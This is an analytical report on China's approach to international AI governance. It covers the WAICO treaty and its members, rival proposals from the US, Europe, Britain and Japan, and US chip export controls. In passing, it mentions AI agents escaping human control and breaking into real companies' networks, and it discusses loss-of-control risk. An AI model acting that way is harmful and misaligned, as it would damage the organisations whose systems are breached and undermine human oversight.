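Chinese officials object to selective groupings and want the United Nations to lead on AI instead. In July 2026 they also launched their own intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). KBC is the state broadcaster of Kenya, one of WAICO's founders.

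### The argument as Beijing makes it

The argument is that AI can affect people in every country, so rules that a few governments wrote among themselves have little authority over the rest. A model released in California or Hangzhou reaches users almost everywhere, and an AI agent that escapes human control can break into a network in a country with no AI industry. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for a framework built on "broad-based consensus" and said that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, Xinhua reported.

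The word "enterprise" was probably aimed at American AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that progress "should be slower", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A slowdown that American companies arranged among themselves would still exclude everyone else from the decision.

Many people outside China accept this premise. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say. He attended at Xi's invitation, according to The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body*, but a UN secretary-general would probably say the same elsewhere.

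Beijing also considers lack of access to AI a harm, and wants governments to weigh it alongside the harms AI may cause. Laos and Lesotho, both founders of WAICO, have no frontier laboratories whose models might escape human control. They are more immediately concerned with getting computing power, models that work in local languages, and tools for clinics and farms. Xi asked countries to help the Global South, meaning developing countries, and to avoid "new historical injustice" in AI (quoted in Xiong, 2026, *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*). Xiong, who defends WAICO, adds that developing states need the means to build or run any AI system before they need rules for frontier models.

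Some of those states suspect that rich countries will use safety as an excuse to withhold technology. The Indian Express takes this worry seriously, noting that governments have used environmental standards, child labour and intellectual property to justify trade restrictions. It also cites a case from June 2026, when the American developer Anthropic suddenly shut down its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after the US government directed it to suspend access for all non-US nationals. This was one government's order, not a multilateral safety rule, and none of the declarations that China stayed out of restricts access in this way. But a foreign hospital that relied on one of these models would still have lost it overnight, whatever the US government's reasons.

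China's case also rests on respect for sovereignty, which WAICO names as a basic principle, according to Xiong. In practice, each government decides which AI systems to permit and what content they may show users, and no outside body can overrule it. The New Delhi Declaration showed that this idea is popular well beyond China. It also suits Beijing because it shields China's political content rules from foreign criticism.

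Xiong reports a more ambitious version from Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. Shen argues that cooperation usually means wealthy firms letting developing countries use a finished platform, which leaves those countries dependent on its owner. Shen thinks it should mean building capability together, so that each country has its own infrastructure, trained people and data, and can set and enforce its own rules. This is a good argument against dependence, including dependence on Chinese suppliers.

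Finally, Chinese officials oppose drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive blocs. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", a phrase that became the theme of China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026). He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", apparently meaning American controls on advanced chips. Many people understood him that way, according to KBC's *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance* (2026). The implied complaint is that a government can't reasonably ask China to cooperate on AI while trying to hold back China's AI industry.

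The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily took the same line in November, after the San Francisco Declaration. Its article *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, by staff reporters, said that taking part in AI governance should not be a privilege that a handful of countries grant. It proposed judging any set of rules by how widely countries accept it and carry it out.

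KBC's commentary lists four principles from Xi's speech: open collaboration, AI that stays safe and under meaningful human oversight, respect for cultural diversity, and stronger multilateral governance through the UN. The commentary notes that similar themes appear in the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, and in the G7's Hiroshima process. It says China's proposal differs in its model of governance.

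Nothing in China's four stated principles would stop it from agreeing that developers must test models before release, since a Chinese company can run the tests and a Chinese regulator can read the results without infringing China's sovereignty. The principles are harder to reconcile with letting foreigners write the tests or check for themselves whether the company ran them properly.

### From proposal to treaty

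Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai that had until then been mostly an industry fair. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) reports that China and Zambia also formed a group at UN headquarters to promote training and other AI capacity-building. For a year no country publicly announced that it would join WAICO. The Chinese government was still describing preparations on 17 June 2026, when it presented a white paper on global governance and welcomed all parties to take part, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

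A month later, on 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The newsletter aicentral infers that a good deal of quiet bilateral diplomacy came first, which seems very likely given that 29 governments sent people with authority to sign on the same day. The signers included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

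Press accounts differ on whether the figure of 29 includes China. The Indian Express wrote of 29 countries "along with China", but Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* gives a full list of 29 names, including China's. Supercar Blondie is not an authority on treaties, but its list is consistent with aicentral's regional counts and the ministry's total.

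Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37. In November, Guo gave the number of founding members as 38, so one more country had presumably signed by then.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
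|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

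The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea are all missing from WAICO. India is missing too, and Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) describes its absence as a decision to stay out. India often presents itself as a voice for developing countries, so its absence makes it harder for WAICO to claim that it speaks for the Global South as a whole. Xiong's statement that all the founders come from the Global South is wrong, or at least uses the term loosely, since few people would include Russia or Serbia.

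The signers still have to ratify the agreement, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. The standing committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, Guo said China had been the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to Xinhua.

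Reports in July that WAICO was already operational were therefore premature. Such treaties usually take effect after a set number of ratifications. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement doesn't give the number for WAICO, but a single ratification is unlikely to be enough. The other founders may be slow to ratify, and some may never do so, because getting a vote through parliament and paying a membership fee is much harder than signing at a ceremony.

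On the same day as the Paris Call, Guo also invited more countries to join WAICO. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the legislature had acted on a Friday and Guo was answering a question about it at the Monday briefing.

### What WAICO's members would take on

It is unclear what the agreement will bind its members to do once it takes effect. The foreign ministry describes the organisation only in terms of principles, as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, works by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and guides AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

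RCC, a body through which post-Soviet states cooperate on communications, gives a more concrete account in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Six of those states signed on the first day. The document lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable, and supporting an open-source ecosystem. WAICO's objectives include safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, as well as wider access.

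Neither account mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors. That doesn't prove the agreement has none, because a summary of a few paragraphs can easily leave out an article of a treaty. But the silence would be odd if WAICO did have such a duty. The Chinese government was trying to attract members in a summer when AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so a safety duty would have been worth advertising. Guo didn't mention one in November either, when he said that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

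The work on standards could still matter for safety. If WAICO's members agreed on a common way to measure and record how much a model will help with a cyberattack, a regulator in Jakarta could compare a Chinese developer's test report with another company's. The regulator would still have to trust the developer, since a common standard gives nobody the right to check. The members may also have more ordinary standards in mind, such as data formats or how different companies' software connects.

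China's own offers focus on access to AI, and none would require anyone to inspect a Chinese model. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also announced cooperation centres with regional groupings such as the African Union and the Arab League, and plans to bring China's Mazu weather-prediction system to thirty countries. Better storm warnings are a real benefit, but the training is modest, since 1,000 places a year across more than a hundred developing countries comes to fewer than ten each.

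Access and safety conflict most over the support for open-source AI. At the same Shanghai conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model, and said it would publish the trained parameters within days. Published parameters are close to ideal for a government worried about being cut off, because neither Washington nor Beijing can take back a copy that already runs on that government's own machines. But nobody could recall a dangerous model either, so WAICO would have to ask for tests before publication. Neither RCC nor the foreign ministry lists this among WAICO's tasks.

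Legal force is a poor guide to what an AI agreement requires on safety. The signers of the Paris Call accepted fairly detailed procedures in a text that no court can enforce, while WAICO's founders chose a binding treaty whose published aims contain no safety procedure. By becoming the first country to ratify the treaty, China showed that it is willing to take on international obligations about AI. But WAICO provides little evidence either way about whether China would accept obligations about the safety of its own models.

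### WAICO and the United Nations

Guo calls the UN the main channel for global AI governance, but WAICO is not a UN body. According to China Economic Review, the Chinese business outlet Caixin described it as part of a push to shape governance outside the UN system. That is hard to reconcile with the official position. The UN also has its own process, the Global Dialogue on AI, and a foreign ministry with three people working on technology can't prepare properly for every forum that invites it.

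There is no legal contradiction, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is also a separate organisation with its own members, and it reports to the UN. The foreign ministry's summary of WAICO refers to the Charter but mentions no such reporting arrangement. Guterres's presence at the signing ceremony lent the organisation some standing, as aicentral observes, but it did not make him or the UN responsible for what WAICO does.

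China could reasonably answer that the UN would settle the rules, while WAICO would help countries acquire the technology and staff to apply them. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry had earlier described the proposal as a practical way for China to practise multilateralism, which fits this answer. Much depends on what WAICO's members do with their draft standards. If they send the drafts to UN bodies, where every state can amend them, the claim that the UN comes first will look sincere. If the drafts go straight into the purchasing rules of 38 governments, WAICO will have become a separate rule-writing group, though a larger one than the G7.

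### Who was left out elsewhere

China's defenders have a strong point about exclusion. Of the 29 countries that signed in Shanghai on the first day, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya were among the original signers of the Bletchley Declaration, which began the series of safety summits. The other 25 had no part in drafting it. More broadly, according to KBC's commentary, advanced economies developed most of today's AI rules with limited participation from developing countries, many of which now feel they have had little influence.

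AI governance bodies differ in their agendas as well as in whom they invite. The newsletter aicentral cites an academic study from June 2026 that compared WAICO with fifteen existing AI governance bodies. Eight of them were Western or like-minded institutions, and none of the eight put development at the centre of its agenda. A body set up to test frontier models has good reason to concentrate on them, but together the eight left a gap on development that China was quick to fill.

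Xiong overstates the contrast between WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France promoted from 2020 with the support of the OECD. He calls the partnership's participants wealthy economies, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organisations. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the international network of AI safety institutes. Science and Technology Daily itself cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that many middle powers are joining everything instead of choosing sides.

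WAICO has a milder exclusion problem of its own. The countries that signed at the end of July accepted a text that 29 others had already signed, much as the members of Japan's Friends Group accepted the G7's principles. The drafting wasn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Lesotho or Laos changed any of the text. WAICO differs from the G7 in that Beijing keeps inviting every country to join, but joining a finished treaty doesn't give a country a share in writing it, which is what China argues for.

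### Influence, delay and dilution

Critics of WAICO mostly see it as a bid for influence. KBC's commentary, though friendly to much of Xi's speech, calls the organisation part of a broader strategy to shape the future structure of AI governance. Outlook Business links the launch to China's rivalry with the United States and argues that Beijing wants to build influence while the global AI ecosystem is still forming.

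WAICO could serve China's interests in several ways. Officials trained on Chinese systems may later buy them. Standards written in Shanghai may suit the companies that already build to them. Governments that receive training and weather forecasts may be more willing to support China's wording in a UN vote. This is all inference, as WAICO has yet to start work. Hosts of international initiatives generally hope for similar benefits, and France also had its own interests in convening the Paris Call. China's self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and developing countries can gain from a body that also serves China.

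A voting rule or budget that gives China control would support the critics' case. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement covers neither. WAICO would come close to the equality that Chinese officials praise if each member has one vote and the secretariat recruits widely. But the other members' votes may have little effect if China pays most of the bills and picks the senior staff.

Another objection to the UN route would apply even if China's motives were entirely good. The UN has 193 members, and when they work by consensus, any determined government can delay a text or have its strongest provision removed. For example, a draft might require developers to halt a model if it passes a set threshold in a cyberattack test. One government might object to the threshold, another to the test, and a third might want an exception for national security. The final text might well ask states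 to "consider appropriate measures", which every government could sign without any developer having to do anything differently.

Some critics go further and suspect that Beijing calls for universal consensus because this lets it support AI safety at little risk, since the consensus may never arrive. No public evidence shows that Beijing thinks this way. The suspicion is difficult to confirm or dismiss, because a government that sincerely believed in the UN and one that was stalling would say much the same things for years.

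How much the delay matters depends on how soon the dangers come. ETV Bharat quotes the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If that estimate is right, spending five years on drafting at the United Nations would mean accepting a great deal of risk for the sake of legitimacy. Someone who thinks the worst risks are decades away would see time to include countries such as Laos and Lesotho.

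A smaller group can move faster, but a quick text that leaves out both China and the United States, as the Paris Call does, is not obviously worth more than a slow one that includes them. Intergovernmental bodies can also move quickly. China gathered 29 signatures for WAICO less than a year after proposing it in a speech, no doubt partly because signatories had to commit to very little.

### The UN institution in the Call for Control

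The Call for Control is awkward for Beijing because it suggests the kind of UN-based institution that China's argument seems to favour, yet China has not endorsed the Call. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa all signed the WAICO agreement in July, and their leaders were on the Call's first list in September, so WAICO membership is compatible with support for the Call. China may have wanted no competitor to WAICO, which it had just launched, but if so, these three members did not share the concern.

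China might still object to how the Call came about. Finland and Norway launched a finished text with a chosen group of leaders, and a government that believes all states should write the rules could fairly ask to negotiate a new text at the UN. But the Call leaves UN member states to design any institution, which is the role China says they should have.

The outside checking that the Call points towards is a more likely obstacle, which the sovereignty principle would explain. Chinese officials can support the UN as a place where equal states negotiate without wanting it to inspect Chinese laboratories. WAICO's published aims don't include inspections, so China could ratify that agreement and not endorse the Call without changing its principles. No Chinese official has given this as the reason.

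China's absence from the Call is a reason to doubt that UN involvement alone would win its support for a serious proposal. But most UN members were absent too, so it is not good evidence that China's support for the UN is a pretence. Beijing could settle much of the doubt by drafting a proposal for a UN body with powers to test or inspect, or by explaining publicly why it does not want one.

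## What other governments want from AI rules

China has proposed UN-led rules, but other governments have their own priorities. The United States wants each country to write its own rules. Finland, Norway, Canada and the European Union want mandatory tests and some common oversight, and Britain hopes for an agreement through the G20 group of large economies. Many developing countries mainly want access to the technology. These positions affect what China would gain by signing an agreement and what it risks by staying out.

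### The United States

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen, where he was Xi Jinping's guest, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its few bad elements needed careful management.

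Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued at the New Delhi summit in February that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance*. He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. In September he told the UN Security Council that his government supports international discussion but rejects a global regulator, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reported that he warned in the same speech that discussion must not "drift towards global governance".

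US officials accept some rules. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that in New Delhi Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity". At the Security Council, he said the US government was working with leading laboratories on testing new models, and he urged other countries to legislate for their own people. Much of this resembles Chinese officials' own principle of sovereignty.

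The two governments disagree more about where countries should cooperate. China names the UN, while the United States prefers to work with partners it chooses. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group. He promoted "innovation sovereignty", which he contrasted with trying to build every part of the technology at home. According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), the administration wanted countries to pursue innovation sovereignty through partnerships among free-market economies. China would be unlikely to qualify for these partnerships.

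The American position makes it easier for China to stay out of a safety text, partly because other governments can't easily single out China for criticism when the United States, the leading AI power, is absent too. Joining without the United States could also put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. If a text required developers to hold back each new model for two months of tests and American laboratories were exempt, a Chinese company that complied would lose customers to them during those months. A duty to publish a summary of known risks would do much less competitive harm, so American absence discourages China more from accepting limits and burdensome procedures than from accepting principles.

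US opposition also lets China support UN oversight without having to show soon what it would accept. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That position may be sincere, but nobody will ask China to sign an inspection agreement as long as the US blocks such a framework.

American refusals give China a chance to look responsible by comparison. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. China could have increased the contrast by endorsing the Call for Control, which was open for signature that week, but it did not.

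### Finland, Norway, Canada and the EU

The Nordic initiators of the Call for Control, by contrast, think national rules are not enough. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the initiative responded to concerns that AI companies' own representatives had raised, A News reported. He compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an AI agency is awkward for China and the United States. IAEA inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, choose which civilian sites to open to them. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss most frontier models. To be useful, it would have to require more of both countries than the IAEA does.

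The Call's request that companies give "qualified evaluators" enough access is the part most likely to discourage governments from joining. A company might fear losing trade secrets, and a government might fear that a foreign evaluator would pass on a model's weaknesses to an intelligence service. But the text published by the President of Finland does not say that evaluators must be foreign or who decides whether they are qualified. If a Chinese institute could evaluate Chinese models, signing would be much less risky for Beijing, though other governments would have less reason to trust the results.

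The Call's provision on access to expertise in every region is close to what China asks for on behalf of developing countries, though the signers committed no money to it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). His support makes it harder for Beijing to object that the Call bypasses the UN.

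Interest in verification extends beyond the Nordic countries. Canada and the European Commission joined the Call on the first day, and Canada later signed the Paris Call. In the version of the Paris Call that the Élysée published, the signers say they agree on the need for a predictable regulatory framework and for quick results in several areas, including verification.

The EU also has a binding law, the AI Act, which requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A Chinese developer with European customers may therefore have to do some of this whether or not Beijing signs a multilateral commitment. That could make signing easier, because the company would already be doing part of the work, but it could also persuade Beijing that signing would add little except obligations at home.

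European governments don't always follow Washington on AI. When the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact in November 2026, EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A safety text led by these governments is harder for China to dismiss as part of an American bloc, though China can still object that it had no share in the drafting.

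### Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan have long put more weight on cooperation between their AI safety institutes than on a new international authority. Britain's position changed noticeably on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety, a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

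- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was reacting partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That would go well beyond exchanging test methods. But he also said Britain did not have a monopoly on wisdom or an approach everyone must adopt, and he offered the institute's expertise to other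 countries.

China belongs to the G20, so it would be included in negotiations on the compact and could not easily complain of exclusion. Staying out would be more conspicuous than it was with the Paris Call. The United States is also a member, and because the G20 normally works by consensus, it could weaken the text by objecting before China had to take a position on expert checks. China would find a compact much easier to accept if each country could appoint its own experts.

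Liam Byrne, the member of parliament who published the transcript, told Burnham that the American developer Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about its safety work. Anthropic's chief executive is among those calling for outside evaluators. If a company that invites scrutiny also limits what outsiders can publish, China's reluctance to open its laboratories would not by itself be a sign of bad faith.

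Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the online part of the Paris Call meeting and treated loss of control as a cross-border security problem. She said countries could share the goal of safe frontier AI but take different approaches to it, including to oversight. Her government did not join the final text, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told reporters that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach.

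This is strong evidence that the Dutch government was wrong to list Japan as a signatory, at least when it published the list. It also casts doubt on whether Britain and Sierra Leone signed, since they too appear only on the Dutch list.

Japan's tolerance of different approaches should suit China, because a text based on it could leave Chinese regulators in charge of Chinese models. Japan's preferred venues suit China less. Takaichi promised to promote the Hiroshima process, which began in the G7, and to hold an AI summit soon under Japan's updated "Free and Open Indo-Pacific" policy. Beijing has long suspected that this policy aims to contain China. If Japan invites Chinese officials, they might like the text but still hesitate to be associated with the policy.

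The G7 may also create a more permanent body. Its digital ministers discussed frontier AI online on 20 October 2026, and the chair's statement included a specialist high-level group as an option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). China would have no seat in such a group unless the G7 members opened it to others.

### India, Russia and developing countries

India showed its position most clearly at the summit it hosted in New Delhi, where the declaration combined voluntary principles with wider access to AI. The summit also brought more countries from Latin America and Africa into the discussion. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, told NBC News (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea that AI is a race between the United States and China. This is his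 interpretation, not an official statement of Indian policy.

China gives up little by signing an Indian-led text, as the New Delhi summit showed, and would lose some goodwill among developing countries by staying out. But India competes with China to speak for those countries and did not join WAICO, the organisation that China promotes. If India keeps organising broad summits with voluntary texts, China can regularly take part in global AI diplomacy without being asked to share test results.

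Russia's position is hard to establish. It was among the first countries to sign the WAICO agreement, which suggests that it is comfortable with a body China promotes, but it is not named in the Bletchley Declaration or the Call for Control. President Vladimir Putin called for unity and "a constructive agenda for cooperation" at the APEC summit, according to Boston 25 News' *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, but those remarks don't show where Russia stands on model testing. Russian support would leave China less isolated in a UN debate over inspections, though how much it would change China's decision is a guess.

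Developing countries don't have a single position. Most of the governments that joined WAICO have no frontier developers to regulate, and they care more about access and training than about model tests. When China backs texts on capacity-building, it gains their support and goodwill, and perhaps customers, and has to give up very little control over its own models.

The United States is competing for the same governments and, like China, tells them that safety rules could hold them back. Kratsios says that a focus on safety keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and Chinese officials similarly call lack of access a harm. Kratsios offers open markets and national capacity as the remedy, while China offers training places and a new organisation.

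Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and also endorsed the Call for Control, which shows that governments can want access and still support oversight. If more African governments endorsed the Call, China would find it more awkward to stay out, because it can dismiss criticism from Finland more easily than a request from countries whose interests it claims to defend.

### The positions compared

The table compares the positions on four questions. Most entries for Russia are "Unclear" because it has joined WAICO but has no clear public position on the other questions.

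| Government or group | Binding or voluntary | UN or smaller group | Outside access to models | Help for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National laws only | Chosen partners; no global regulator | US government works with US laboratories | Through open markets |
| Finland, Norway, Canada, EU | Voluntary text asking for mandatory tests | A possible UN-based institution | Yes, for qualified evaluators | Yes, scientific capacity and evaluation |
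| Britain | Legal form not stated | G20 | Yes, possibly inside laboratories | Expertise of its institute |
| Japan | Several approaches | G7 process and its own planned summit | Cooperation on risk assessment | Not a main theme |
| India | Voluntary | Broad summits | Not part of the New Delhi text | Central |
| Russia | Unclear | WAICO member | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developing countries | Varied | WAICO for many; some also support a UN institution | Kenya and South Africa support it | Central |

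The difficult questions are who may examine a model and which governments write the rules. Negotiating a text through the G20 or the UN could resolve the question of who writes the rules, but the text could still fail because governments disagree about who may examine a model. Legal force is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, because none of these governments is currently asking China to sign a binding AI safety treaty. Help for developing countries is not an obstacle either, because China already wants it and several other governments are willing to include it.

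American officials haven't offered foreign evaluators a right to examine American models either, and China might reasonably ask for the same treatment. An agreement that applied equally to both countries would remove that complaint, but the US government currently rejects the kind of institution that could run it.

### Is China the main holdout?

Signature records give little support to the claim that China is the main holdout. Of the seven prominent civilian texts issued since 2023, China is missing from only one more than the United States is. Neither country signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. The United States signed without China only in Seoul in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

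The American record has been worse since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Governments have issued four of the seven texts in that time. China signed two, the Paris summit statement and the New Delhi Declaration, and the United States signed only the declaration. Brookings found the American signature noteworthy because the administration had criticised multilateral organisations and left several. All the other G7 members also endorsed the declaration.

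Trump and Kratsios have explicitly rejected global AI governance, while Chinese officials support it in principle. But if China signs no demanding commitments, its support may contribute no more than open opposition would. Washington has at least made its objection clear, while Beijing has never explained why it did not endorse the Call for Control.

A count of governments also leaves out companies' commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so it covers some of the leading American models even though the US government stayed out. Chinese developers made their best-known safety pledge within China. For outside testing of models, China might therefore still be a larger gap than the United States, although company promises are voluntary and the Paris Call gives developers wide discretion to limit evaluation.

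Japan's decision not to endorse the Paris text is another reason to be careful with the word "holdout". Its prime minister took part in the meeting, accepted the danger of loss of control and stressed international cooperation, so few people would conclude that Japan opposes AI safety. China's absence is even weaker evidence of opposition, because it isn't known whether France invited China.

Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI safety regulation and would work on it together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This doesn't contradict his speech at APEC, because two governments can agree on safety measures without a global regulator. The G20 will be a better test of both countries, first in Miami in December 2026 and then under Britain's presidency. Both are members, so if either rejects the Manchester Compact, it will be harder to attribute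 the rejection to who was invited.

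## Chip controls, mistrust and talks with the United States

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to a common explanation, these controls are a main reason China hesitates over AI safety commitments. The controls persuade Beijing that Americans invoke security to hold China back. Beijing then suspects safety proposals of the same purpose, and safety talks become tied to disputes over trade and technology. Official statements and events since 2024 support some parts of this explanation much better than others.

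The suspicion has a plausible basis. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so Chinese companies that can't buy them must use weaker hardware or rent the chips abroad. If both countries agreed to stop training models above a certain size, China would stay behind, partly because of the American controls, and a Chinese official could reasonably object to that. President Trump has the opposite worry, that a slowdown would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Both objections apply to limits on development, and much less to a duty to report accidents, which would not slow either side's training.

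### What Washington has restricted, and why

In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, CNA reported. This was apparently meant to stop those companies from buying through a subsidiary. China replied the next month with sweeping export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that makers of magnets and electronics depend on. Both governments then shelved their measures under a trade truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls and end retaliation against US chipmakers. Washington put off the subsidiaries rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, and the two sides have since extended the truce to 10 January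 2027.

The two governments had thus included both technology controls and tariffs in a single deal nearly a year before their September 2026 AI talks. The episode also shows that China has its own controls to bargain with.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls further, this time for third countries. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced American chip may still be able to train a model on one by renting computing time in a Malaysian data centre, for example. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the rule as closing a potential loophole in the existing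 controls. Washington justifies those controls by citing concern that the chips could strengthen China's military and its AI capabilities.

The five countries have different political alignments. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, while Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founders of WAICO, the AI organisation that China promotes. The rule therefore looks more like an attempt to block a particular way round the controls than a penalty for siding with Beijing.

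A bill before the US Congress since April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would go further by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chip controls already limit what Chinese companies can buy, and equipment controls make it harder for them to produce their own chips. The bill's title suggests that its sponsors also want allied governments to apply matching restrictions, which would make sense because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such measures would probably be "a pretty big red line" for China.

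American policy on chip exports has shifted back and forth. Before the Shenzhen trip, Trump put off tougher chip limits, according to US media reports cited by CNA, and said nobody would want to insult China just before arriving. He also suggested that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. After the trip, he called exports of advanced chips "destructive" and said he would bar American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

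Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, also wants tighter chip controls. He said in November that he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia exports. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that China sees an internal fight in Washington and does not really know whom it can talk to. Even a Chinese negotiator who accepts that the controls have a real security purpose might doubt that an American promise will hold for more than a few months.

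A scandal at Nvidia has added to the suspicion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over reports about his relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the board reappointed him on 23 November, according to the Slovak agency TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Trump said he was satisfied that Huang posed no security threat. Guo thought that a related scandal, over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, had probably made talks on AI safety less likely.

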